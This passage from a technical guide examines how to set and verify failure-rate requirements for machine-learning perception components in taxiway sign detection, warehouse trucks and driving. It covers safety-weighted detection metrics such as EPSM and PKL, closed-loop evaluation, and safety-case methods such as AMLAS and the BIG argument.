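As with the stopped car, a miss in one image makes a miss in the next more likely, for instance when low sun washes out the sign.

The three invented networks below all miss 10% of images, and the component confirms a sign after six detections each time.

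| How the misses occur | Signs the component fails to confirm | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate for every sign | 0.005% | A quarter of it |
| The network misses 48% of images for the 5% of signs in low sun, and 8% for the rest | 1.7% | 84 times |
| The network misses every image of one sign in ten and no images of the others | 10% | 500 times |

The second row differs only in that some signs are harder to detect than others, as in almost any real set of signs. Misses are still independent within each approach. An average across easy and hard conditions can therefore hide most of the danger. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for tracking the performance of safety-relevant AI components, estimates a separate failure probability for each situation and weights it by how often the situation occurs. In a test on driving images, this revealed weaknesses and gaps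 in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

The failure rate could be even higher than in the third row. Seven misses are enough to stop the component from confirming a sign, so the worst case is a network that misses either exactly seven images or none on each approach. With an average of 1.2 misses per approach, the component would then fail to confirm the sign on about 17% of approaches, more than 850 times the limit. Guaranteeing the limit without assuming anything about how misses cluster would require a miss rate below about 1 image in 8,600, instead of 1 in 10.

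The miss rate allowed by the binomial formula also changes relatively little when the target becomes stricter. If the limit were 100 times lower, at 2 missed signs in a million, the formula would still allow a miss rate of 0.0615 per image, about half the earlier figure. The formula assumes that misses are independent, and a failure requires seven of them, so a small reduction in the miss rate per image makes failure much less likely. On a real taxiway, misses may not be independent, because one patch of glare can cause all seven.

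The image test can't rule out that the network never recognises some signs. If 1 sign in 5,000 is one that the network never recognises, those signs alone use up the component's entire failure limit. They add only 0.0002 to the average miss rate, and the test, with its 26,393 images, measures that rate only to within 0.012, which is 60 times as large.

### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, so the binomial model's assumption of independence doesn't hold, but uses the model only to set requirements, not to verify them. The binomial calculation produces a sensible specification for the network. Engineers then have to test the finished component on realistic, correlated images against all the requirements, including the original limit on missed signs.

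This is a good reason to keep the method, but Pai also claims that the requirements meet the failure limit "by construction". That is true only if the misses are independent. The network in the third row of the table has the required 90% recall, and the confirmation rule works as specified, yet the component fails to confirm 500 times as many signs as the limit allows. Passing the image-level requirements therefore doesn't show that the component meets the limit per sign.

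Pai also argues that random misses are the worst behaviour the limit allows, because a network that misses at random falls between one that is always right and one that is always wrong. But these three networks have different miss rates. Among networks that miss 10% of images, one with clustered misses is much more dangerous than one with random misses.

A safe network can also fail the image-level requirement, just as one could fail a per-frame score in the stopped-car example. A network that detects every sign in alternate images misses signs at five times the permitted rate, but it always produces the six detections the component needs.

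The per-sign requirement therefore has to take precedence, and the team has to test it directly by running the whole component on recordings of complete approaches and counting each approach once. By the zero-failure calculation in the previous section, showing a failure rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes 14,978 independent approaches without a failure at 95% confidence, or 34,536 at 99.9% confidence.

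These numbers are large but similar in size to the 26,393 independent images. If every image has to come from a separate approach to be independent, the team may as well record the whole approach and test whether the component misses the sign. But even a component that misses 1 sign in 20,000, the rate the binomial formula gives for the required network, has just a 47% chance of completing 14,978 approaches without a failure.

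Recordings from ordinary flights could supply some of the approaches. Twenty aircraft that each made four flights a day and encountered two signs per flight would need 94 days to collect 14,978 recordings. But pilots normally turn away from No Entry signs, so few recordings would show an aircraft heading straight for one. Many would also show the same signs at the same airports. A team would still have to stage approaches at unusual signs, at night and in bad weather.

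A smaller trial can reveal clustering much sooner. If a network has an independent 10% chance of missing each image, about 26 approaches in 1,000 should contain four or more misses, and about four should contain five or more. If the team finds 80 with four or more, the binomial model doesn't fit. Even one unconfirmed sign in 1,000 approaches would be a strong warning, since the model predicts one in about 20,000. The engineers can then look for what the difficult approaches have in common, such as low sun or a faded sign, before running the full test.

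### False alerts, abnormal images and changing conditions

Pai's calculation covers only approaches where there is a sign, and it assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for one. The paper leaves false alerts to future work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

Requiring fewer detections to confirm a sign lets the network miss it in more images, but makes false alerts more likely. For example, suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images that don't contain one, again with independent errors. A ten-minute taxi contains about 500 sets of 12 images.

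| Detections needed to confirm | Highest miss rate per image that meets the limit | Chance of a false alert in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 0.172 | 8.8% |
| 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 0.55% |
| 7 of 12 | 0.083 | 0.02% |

An inadvertent alert is also a malfunction of minor severity. The limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour allows a probability of about 0.4% over a four-hour flight, so in this invented case the six-detection rule would exceed it through false alerts alone. Requiring seven detections would solve that problem, but a network with a miss rate of 0.1 would then miss too many real signs. The team would have to improve the network, and they would not have discovered this if they had considered only missed signs in the derivation.

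Abnormal images raise a similar difficulty. Machine-learning researchers usually treat robustness, or how well a model handles disturbed or unusual inputs, separately from its performance on ordinary new images. Pai proposes that future work divide a single permitted error rate between the two, but the limit of 0.124 leaves little error to divide. If a network misses 10% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones, and 5% of images are foggy, its overall miss rate is 12.5%, just above the limit.

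The derivation also assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and captures the scene accurately. The fault tree includes random hardware failures, but mud on the lens is neither a hardware failure nor a weakness of the network. A definition that applies "whatever the cause" covers mud, so a team using this method should add a separate event for it to the tree and give that event part of the allowance.

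The miss rate, like any failure probability, holds only for the mix of inputs used to estimate it. Pai says that engineers should consider how long that mix is likely to remain stable. A team could give the failure target an expiry date, or repeat part of the test whenever the airline adds an airport.

### The earlier derivation and later work

The 2024 study reached a looser requirement for the same system. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues required detections in only five of 12 images and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image. They used the Poisson distribution, although they acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. The Poisson distribution describes counts with no upper limit, such as calls to a switchboard in an hour, whereas 12 images can't contain more than 12 misses.

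With their figures, the binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per approach, twice the limit. The network would need a miss rate of at most 0.172 to meet the limit with a five-detection rule. Pai's calculation is therefore an improvement, and it also connects the target to a number of test images. But the choice of distribution changes the result by a factor of about two, while clustered misses can change it by a factor of hundreds. A team with limited time should collect whole approaches rather than refine the formula.

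Some later work states requirements at the level of the event. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes an extension of FRET, a tool that translates requirements written in restricted English into formal logic. The extension could express all 21 requirements that an industrial partner supplied for an aviation system that processes sensor data partly with neural networks. One requires the detector to detect each runway incursion within 10 time units with a probability greater than 99.99%.

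This requirement applies to incursions rather than images and includes a deadline, so it would be much harder to satisfy with a misleading average. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that a detector meets it would take 29,956 independent incursions without a failure. The partner analysed the formal requirements against a mathematical model of its system. This analysis can reveal design flaws, but its results depend on the probabilities that engineers put into the model.

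In a July 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues assessed the safety of an AI-assisted system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. They assessed it at several levels to identify failure conditions that arise from the nature of AI, and used structured arguments to find and reduce the risks.

### Guidance from aviation bodies

Aviation has no finished standard for this derivation yet. A joint committee of two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing guidance on developing and assuring aircraft systems with machine learning. The document has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. Some of Pai's work has informed the committee.

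In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft, the committee limited the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excluded systems above development assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. The sign detector should fall within this scope, because a minor failure condition normally calls for the less strict level D.

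The slides describe the approach as performance-based and equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which fits deriving a permitted error rate from a safety target. However, they also describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A team would need the final text to see how the committee reconciles these statements and whether it accepts a miss rate per image as evidence.

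The committee had planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and holding a second. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion report on use cases, which might contain worked examples, is targeted for 30 June 2027. The committee has published a taxonomy, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), but it is not meant to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations.

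Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, is also unfinished. Pai found that the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI did not explain how to derive performance requirements from a safety target. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue, covering more AI techniques and advanced automation, and took comments on it until 12 August. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had still not responded in September to public comments on a separate proposal for binding rules, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. For now, a team that derives a miss rate from a failure target will have to make its own case to the regulator for each step, including any assumption that misses are independent.

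## Weighting errors by the danger they create

A team choosing between two versions of a model will usually compare their scores on a test set. Standard scores don't account for what each error could cause, so the version with the better scores may fail dangerously more often.

Suppose the warehouse team tests two detectors on 2,000 images, each from a different encounter. Half show one person standing in the truck's path, and half show an empty aisle. The truck is travelling at 2 m/s and every miss lasts one second, so it covers 2 m during a miss. It then needs 3 m to stop, plus a margin of 0.5 m. A miss is therefore a dangerous failure if the person is less than 5.5 m ahead.

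| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 200 people less than 5.5 m ahead | 10 | 30 |
| Misses among 800 people further away | 140 | 50 |
| False alarms in 1,000 empty images | 50 | 40 |
| Accuracy (share of all images it gets right) | 90% | 94% |
| Precision (share of its reports that are real people) | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Recall (share of people it finds) | 85% | 92% |
| F1 (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)) | 89.5% | 93.9% |
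| Dangerous failures | 10 | 30 |

Detector B is better on all four standard scores but has three times as many dangerous failures. None of the formulas includes distance or speed, so finding 90 more people far down the aisle outweighs missing 20 more nearby. Average precision, the usual score in detection benchmarks, combines precision at different levels of recall but also counts every person equally.

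Real detectors can also do well on a standard score while making more dangerous misses than a competing system. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, had the best precision for cars but 919 critical misses, compared with 696 for the lidar-only AB3DMOT. Its recall was also lower, so a team that checked both precision and recall would have had some warning. The counts are upper limits, because about 90% of the critical misses involved cars that were not in the vehicle's path.

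### Counting errors inside a danger zone

The simplest correction is to count only the misses that occur where the machine needs to react. For the truck and a person standing still, the length of this danger zone is:

zone length = speed × (delay + length of miss) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + margin

At 2 m/s, this gives the 5.5 m used above. The team then calculates recall only for people inside the zone. Detector A has a recall of 95% and detector B 85%, so the ranking reverses.

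The calculation needs the truck's speed, delay and deceleration, and each person's true position and movement. The zone shrinks to 2.5 m at 1 m/s and grows to 7.5 m at 2 m/s on the wet floor. If someone walks towards the truck at 1 m/s, the zone has to be 9 m long, because they cover another 3.5 m before the truck stops. A team therefore has to recalculate the score whenever the speed limit or the floor changes, even if the detector stays the same.

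The assumed braking rate matters just as much. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian and cyclist safety, counts a collision as avoided only if the system perceives the road user for at least three consecutive frames and early enough for emergency braking at 7.72 m/s². A car at 50 km/h needs about 12.5 m to stop at that rate, excluding any delay, and 25 m at half that rate. A team that assumes hard braking on a dry road may therefore leave out misses that would be dangerous in the rain.

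Pedestrians are hard to fit into a zone because they can change direction suddenly. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested how well existing rules identify critical pedestrians, meaning those a car must detect. Time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) was almost always right when it flagged a pedestrian, but it flagged only 3% of the critical ones. The best existing rule, a set of safe-distance formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), found 28%. The researchers' own rule found 45%, though it predicts pedestrians' movements in much the same way as the method they used to label the test data. They also note that there is no standard definition of a critical object, so two teams can draw different zones around the same car.

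The zone also has a hard edge, so a miss at 5.4 m counts fully and one at 5.6 m doesn't count at all, although the measurement error may be larger than the 0.2 m between them. A score based only on misses also rewards a detector that reports people everywhere. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, acknowledge a similar problem with their safety rule, which requires a detector to cover each object completely and never place it further away than it is. A detector could satisfy the rule by placing every object just in front of the car, but the car would then never move. They therefore use the rule alongside accuracy scores.

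### Weighting errors by severity

A danger zone treats a bruised leg and a death as equal. To separate them, a team can give each person or object a weight:

weighted miss rate = sum of (criticality × severity) for missed objects ÷ the same sum for all objects

Criticality is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the machine needs to detect an object to avoid a collision, and severity is a similar number that measures how bad the collision would be. Some metrics use criticality alone. For example, *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) calculates a "safety-weighted recall" from each object's distance, whether its path leads to a collision, and the time until that collision.

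Weighting an error by severity requires an estimate of the impact speed, the type of road user, a model of injuries and a decision about which harm to attribute to the error. The truck's one-second misses led to impacts at 1.4 m/s for a person 4 m ahead and 2 m/s for a person 2 m ahead. Even with perfect detection, the truck would have hit the person 2 m ahead at 1.4 m/s, so the second miss added only half of the energy of that impact, the same amount as the first miss added. Weighting by total impact energy would give the second miss twice the weight of the first. A team comparing detectors should count only the added harm, since no detector could have prevented the rest.

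### The Volk metric and EPSM

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues combine a danger zone with severity in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025). The 2025 date is that of the online copy, but the group had already presented the metric in 2020 at an IEEE conference on intelligent transportation, according to the reference list of a later paper by some of the same researchers.

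The metric starts with ordinary measures of how accurately a system detects and tracks objects. It lowers these scores if the system is slow to detect an object that has come within the RSS safety distance. If the system misses such an object altogether, the metric multiplies the score by a factor for the worst likely outcome: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. The final score is a weighted average of the detection and tracking scores, and the user chooses the weights.

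In one recorded street scene, a detector finds five of nine road users and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 55.6%. One of the four it misses is a cyclist in the danger zone, and the safety score is 0. Recall would have been the same if all four misses had been harmless. Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in the recording to create a collision, so the example is partly artificial.

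The metric can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. On a simulated motorway, a detector called RRC found only 4% of objects, while YOLOv3 found 23%. RRC still got the higher safety score, 0.19 compared with 0.14, because it found more of the objects that mattered for safety. Both scores fall in the lowest of the metric's five grades, so neither detector was close to good enough.

The later paper is Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, which adds lane detection, since a car that misjudges its lane may drive towards an object that would otherwise be harmless. For objects, EPSM takes criticality mainly from the time to a collision or closest approach. It is about 0.99 one second before a collision, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. The object safety score is:

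score = 1 − (16*w*₀ + 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …) ÷ (16*c*₀ + 4*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

Here *c* is an object's criticality, and *w* is criticality times severity if the detector missed the object and zero if it didn't. The most dangerous miss comes first and counts 16 times, and the next counts four times. (The paper says to sort the weights in increasing order, which would put the least dangerous first, but this is probably a slip because the stated aim is to emphasise the worst case.)

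Suppose a detector finds nine objects, each with a criticality of 0.5, and misses a tenth, a car with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.8. The score is 1 − 12.8 ÷ 22, or 0.42. It would be 0.85 if every object counted once, so the factor of 16 keeps the nine correct detections from hiding the miss.

In the paper's main example, a car approaches an intersection and its detector never finds another car coming from the left on a collision course. Between frame 1 and frame 28, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. F1 stays high because the detector finds most of the other vehicles, and a missed car counts the same no matter how close the crash is.

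Across 159 simulated accident scenarios, F1 averaged 0.97, while the object safety score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. The researchers generated the detections with a statistical imitation of a sensor, which they could adjust to produce dangerous misses, so these figures illustrate how the metric behaves and don't measure the safety of any real detector. The researchers also report that the safety score and the standard scores agree in most scenarios, and that EPSM can't guarantee a vehicle's safety.

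### Judging errors by the action they change

A definition of dangerous failure usually concerns what the system does, such as braking in time. A team can test this by running each recording through the truck's controller twice, once with the true positions of people and once with the detector's output:

missed-action rate = demands on which only the true positions make the truck brake in time ÷ demands on which the true positions make it brake in time

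The method needs the real controller, or a good model of it, and accurate labels for whole recordings. It also works for false alarms, where only the detector's output makes the truck brake.

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced an early metric of this kind for cars, called PKL. It measures how much a detector's errors change the route that a trained planner would choose. People without special training agreed with PKL significantly more often than with standard metrics. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar and colleagues applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found that it was only somewhat correlated with average precision.

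Without a planner, a team can calculate the braking that an error would demand. This is the approach of Kaul and colleagues. If the missed object moves at a constant speed, the formula is:

braking needed = closing speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle would need to brake at 3.2 m/s² to stop in time from 40 m away, and at 7.3 m/s² from 20 m. They class required braking of 4 to 6 m/s² as critical and anything higher as imminent, so a miss that is moderate at 40 m becomes imminent if it lasts until the car is 20 m away. They score each miss by its highest value. For false alarms, they multiply the average braking by the duration to get the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. One phantom object that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed a car by 7.2 m/s.

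By these measures, 65% to 93% of the errors were below the critical thresholds. But the method does not check lanes or road boundaries, so it also flags oncoming cars on the other side of the road. Kaul and colleagues recommend using it to find recordings that engineers should examine, not to replace tests of the whole vehicle.

The main weakness of using a real controller is that the result depends on the controller as much as on the detector. If the truck misses a picker but brakes anyway for a pallet beside him, the error doesn't change what the truck does, so it isn't counted, though the same miss without the pallet would be a dangerous failure. A controller that brakes too late even with correct information would also make some misses look harmless. The team has to rerun the comparison after a controller update.

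### Whether the scores predict collisions

The best check is a closed-loop test, in which a detector's output steers a simulated car and the car's movements determine what the sensors receive next. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 detectors this way on 36 urban routes and measured how closely each score correlated with the number of collisions.

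| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with nearer objects weighted more heavily | 0.955 |
| nuScenes Detection Score, which also measures errors in position, size, direction and speed | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 |

Ordinary average precision did well, which suggests that standard scores carry some information about safety. Weighting by distance probably helped a little, but with only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence intervals for 0.903 and 0.955 overlap (roughly 0.74 to 0.97 and 0.87 to 0.98). Distance weighting also made the scores worse at predicting overall driving quality, because it favoured cautious cars that completed less of their routes. The action-based scores did worst, although they seem closest to the definition of a dangerous failure.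 They averaged path changes of every kind, including harmless ones, and the experiment used only one planner.

The 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and again at the end. The resulting large differences in quality make a high correlation easier to achieve. For a team choosing between two good detectors, a correlation of 0.9 across such a wide range of quality doesn't show that the one with the higher average precision is safer.

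*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from a safety score. In the researchers' earlier simulations, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for average precision, 0.806 for the nuScenes score and 0.925 for the average of the nuScenes score and their own safety score. They designed the metric that correlated best, so an independent test would be more convincing.

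They also changed a driving model's training to give more weight to the parts of objects closest to the car. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while the standard detection score dropped from 52.4% to 51.5%. This is direct evidence that a standard score and safety can move in opposite directions, although the test used recorded traffic that couldn't react to the car.

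The papers on EPSM and the Volk metric include no closed-loop tests, so they don't show whether a car that scores 0.7 crashes less often than one that scores 0.5. A score's name also doesn't guarantee that it predicts how well a car drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight complete driving systems. A combined score from recorded data had a correlation of 0.90 with driving quality in simulation, but its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45.

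Collisions may also be too rare to compare. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested five ways of running a detector in 465 simulated drives each, and recorded between two and eight preventable collisions for each one. If two equally safe systems had ten collisions between them, a split at least as uneven as two and eight would occur about 11% of the time. The study therefore also counted how often the car failed to brake when it needed to, and these counts differed significantly between some of the systems. It describes its results as evidence about braking, not about driving safety. Braking failures are the right thing to count for a team that defines dangerous failure as failing to brake in time.

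### Situations in which the system always fails

Even with a well-chosen weight, an average can hide a dangerous failure if it includes very few examples of the worst situation. Suppose a light-rail train faces 10,000 demands. In 9,980 of them a person is standing or walking on the track, and in 20 a person is lying on it. The detector misses 50 of the people standing or walking and all 20 of those lying down. Its failure rate is 0.7%, which meets a 1% target even though it missed every person lying on the track. Doubling the weight of those 20 cases would raise the rate only to 0.9%.

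Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, make this argument against relying on average performance. They propose a method called SACRED for a hypothetical driverless light-rail system in Berlin. (An unrelated set of motorway metrics has the same name.) Analysts describe where the train will run and list the hazards, then interview drivers or read incident reports to check the list and learn how people currently respond to each one. Next they rank the hazards by importance, and if the interviews revealed a new hazard, they revise the description. In later steps, they plan for failures, compare the design with available technology and set the limits within which the train may operate.

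The paper is an introduction and contains no numerical metric or test results, so it doesn't show that the method finds more hazards than another would. But asking drivers is a sensible way to learn that people sometimes lie on the track, which a team might never discover from its own recordings.

Setting a separate limit for each situation solves this, as with day and night in the recall example. If the detector may miss at most 1% of people lying down and it misses all of them, the team will reject it after the first few tests, whatever its average. Showing that a detector meets the limit takes many more tests, because each situation needs its own 299 failure-free demands, or 2,990 for ten situations.

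Setting more limits also makes a good system more likely to fail at least one. A detector that misses only 0.1% of people in every situation has a 74% chance of completing one set of 299 demands without a miss, but only a 5% chance of completing all ten sets without one. If the team allows one miss per situation and increases each set to 473 demands, the chance of passing all ten rises to 42%. Dividing the situations further, for instance into people lying down by day, at night and in rain, lowers that chance again. A team therefore has to reserve separate limits for situations where it has a reason to expect trouble, and it can set them only for situations that somebody has thought of.

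Rare situations add little to the total, but setting looser limits for them gives a person who has collapsed on the track less protection than one who is walking across it. A team may have good reasons to accept that difference, such as a low speed limit on that stretch of track, but it should record them.

### Value judgments in the weights

Any score that adds different errors together depends on how much each one counts. In the example at the start of the section, suppose a miss inside the danger zone counts *k* times as much as one outside it. Detector A then scores 10*k* + 140 and detector B scores 30*k* + 50, where lower is better. Detector B wins if *k* is below 4.5, and detector A wins if it is above. A report that gave only the final scores would hide the choice of *k*, which determines the winner.

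The published metrics contain many such choices. EPSM's injury model includes the pedestrian's age, so at 50 km/h missing an 80-year-old has a severity of about 0.74 and missing a 40-year-old about 0.64. This may predict injuries accurately, but it also makes some people count for more than others. Both EPSM and the Volk metric treat pedestrians and cyclists as more vulnerable than people in cars. Accident data can't settle whether a metric should give some objects more weight than others. Liao and colleagues argued in 2022 that it shouldn't, and that a car should avoid hitting anything.

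Even the names of the grades involve a judgment. A score of 0.5 is "good" on the Volk metric and "bad" on EPSM, although on both it corresponds to a low probability of minor injuries. A manager who read only the grade could reach opposite conclusions about similar detectors.

The team has to choose one detector, and a single score makes the comparison quick, which is why the designers of both metrics wanted one. Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid a value judgment, since ordinary recall gives every miss the same weight. But a team can keep that judgment visible by setting separate limits for different errors. Kaul and colleagues report braking and steering demands separately because a combined figure could obscure some dangerous cases. The warehouse team could likewise set one limit on misses inside the danger zone and another on needless stops, and use a combined score only to rank the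 detectors that meet both. With a limit of 10% on misses inside the zone, detector A would pass at 5% and detector B would fail at 15%, whatever the value of *k*. The 10% limit is also a value judgment, but the shift manager can understand it and argue for a different figure.

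## Building the safety case on the definition

A limit on misses inside the danger zone helps a team choose a detector, but the warehouse also has to decide whether the truck may run. Many industries base that decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire. The regulator sets goals, and the operator has to show how it meets them.

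The operator also has to define "safe". UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, defines a safe system as one whose remaining risk meets the safety case's own definition of acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this leaves the meaning of "safe" to whoever writes the case. A loose definition can let almost any system pass.

### Where the definition enters the argument

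Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top claim is a goal, and notes beside it give its context, including definitions of its terms. Strategies divide the goal into smaller goals until evidence can support each one. Such an argument holds only where its stated context and assumptions hold, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

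The claim "the truck is acceptably safe" is too vague to test. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replace such a claim with the claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements, and add a side-claim that meeting the list is enough. For the warehouse truck, the written definition can supply the testable claim.

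In this invented argument, people step into the path of a truck with a scanner 1,000 times a year. The site accepts one dangerous failure every five years on average, or 0.02% of demands. The team allots half of that rate to detection and half to the brakes and other parts that the camera and scanner share.

| Claim | Support | What it takes from the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: in aisles 1 to 12, with the lamps on, the loading doors shut and the floor dry, the truck fails dangerously at most once in five years on average | The claims below | The conditions, and the meaning of "fails dangerously" |
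| Acceptability: the site can tolerate that rate | Likely injuries at impact speeds of up to 2 m/s, and a decision signed by the site manager and the pickers' representative | The events that count, which determine how bad the injuries can be |
| Completeness: the list of output errors covers every way the camera component can cause a dangerous failure | The top-down and bottom-up hazard analyses, and the near-miss log | The test of whether an error belongs on the list |
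| Link: detection fails on at most 0.01% of demands | 1% for the camera × 1% for the scanner | The demand, which is the unit of counting |
| Camera: it breaches its statement on at most 1% of demands | Staged demands, each counted once | The camera statement, which the team derived from the definition |
| Scanner: when the camera breaches its statement, the scanner stops the truck in time on at least 99% of demands | Tests on the kinds of people the camera misses, with the camera switched off | The distance and time limits |
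| Shared parts: they cause a dangerous failure on at most 0.01% of demands | Brake tests and maintenance records | The words "whatever the cause", which bring the brakes into the count |
| Changed conditions: the truck stops driving normally within ten seconds if a condition no longer holds | Tests of the door switch and other sensors | The second definition, for operation outside the conditions |

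Writing the argument out this way exposes a problem with the scanner claim. The scanner's 3.5 m zone is too short for a picker who walks towards the truck, and its beam passes under one who leans out from the first shelf. The team has to lengthen the zone and find another protection for the leaning picker before it can claim 99%.

The completeness claim is the hardest to support because nobody can test for errors they haven't thought of. For this claim, Habli and colleagues refer to a separate "confidence argument" that explains how the analysts generated, reviewed and updated the hazardous scenarios. The warehouse team could compare its list of errors with near misses that the analysts hadn't seen. If 40 independent near misses all match errors on the list, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at most about 7% of near misses come from an error that isn't on it. This figure covers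 only near misses that somebody noticed and reported.

### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for producing the part of the safety case that concerns a trained model. It has six stages, which run alongside development, and a poor result at one can send the team back to an earlier one. The truck's definition affects all six:

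1. Scoping sets out the component's role, its environment and the system safety requirements that apply to it. The team takes these from the definition and the context record.
2. Requirements assurance translates the system requirements into requirements for the model and justifies the translation. For the truck, this produces the camera statement.
3. Data management assurance covers the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. The definition's conditions determine which aisles and lighting the images must show, and "plain view" tells the people labelling them whom to mark.
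4. Model learning assurance covers how the developers train and select the model. They should compare candidates by breaches of the camera statement as well as by average precision.
5. Model verification assurance tests the chosen model on data that the developers didn't use, and the team counts breaches per demand.
6. Model deployment assurance checks that the component still meets the system requirements once it is on the truck.

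AMLAS starts from existing system safety requirements, and Paterson and colleagues leave hazard analysis to other methods. A team that begins without a definition of dangerous failure therefore has nothing to translate in the second stage. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the method always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. A definition such as "The truck must not endanger pickers" is therefore too vague. The definition needs to state distances and deadlines, from which engineers can derive performance requirements, and list the conditions in which the model has to maintain that performance.

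The definition also has to cover more than missed objects. Paterson and colleagues give the example of traffic signs. A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed, but a car that recognises a sign correctly and misjudges its location can also be dangerous. On a motorway, it may obey a sign meant only for the exit and stop abruptly on the main carriageway.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 separate pieces of safety evidence in the AMLAS process. The list makes it easier to find a missing document, but a complete set doesn't prove that the requirement in stage two was the right one. The original method covers models that learn from labelled examples before release, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn from rewards.

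### The BIG argument

AMLAS covers one model, so a team still needs an argument for the whole system. Habli and colleagues propose a structure they call BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded. It has four linked modules:

- The ethics argument considers safety alongside benefits, human autonomy and fairness. Its top claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fall equitably on everyone affected.
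- The system argument claims that the AI system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside its defined operating context.
- An argument for a purpose-specific model follows AMLAS and claims that the model meets the safety requirements allocated to it.
- An argument for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, covers dangerous capabilities and the controls on them.

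A system can use either kind of model argument, or both if the developers built a specialised model on a general one.

BIG requires more of a definition than AMLAS does. The system argument depends on what counts as dangerous when the loading doors are open, so the truck's second definition is essential. The ethics argument depends on who bears the risk. If night cleaners have most of the dangerous encounters and get none of the benefit from faster deliveries, an average rate for the site would hide that, so the team should be able to break down its count of dangerous failures by the group exposed.

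One of the paper's examples is a satellite that detects wildfires with a neural network and alerts the emergency services. The first hazard is that the services miss a fire. To control this hazard, the system has to locate a fire to within 200 m, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. The second hazard is a false alert that sends crews to the wrong place. To control this one, the system must raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month.

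The 95% figure applies only to fires that the instrument captures. A fire that starts and spreads between passes doesn't count against it, even though the emergency services still miss that fire. The three-hour limit covers this case because it runs from the start of the fire. A reviewer who looked only at the network's detection rate would not know whether the system met that limit.

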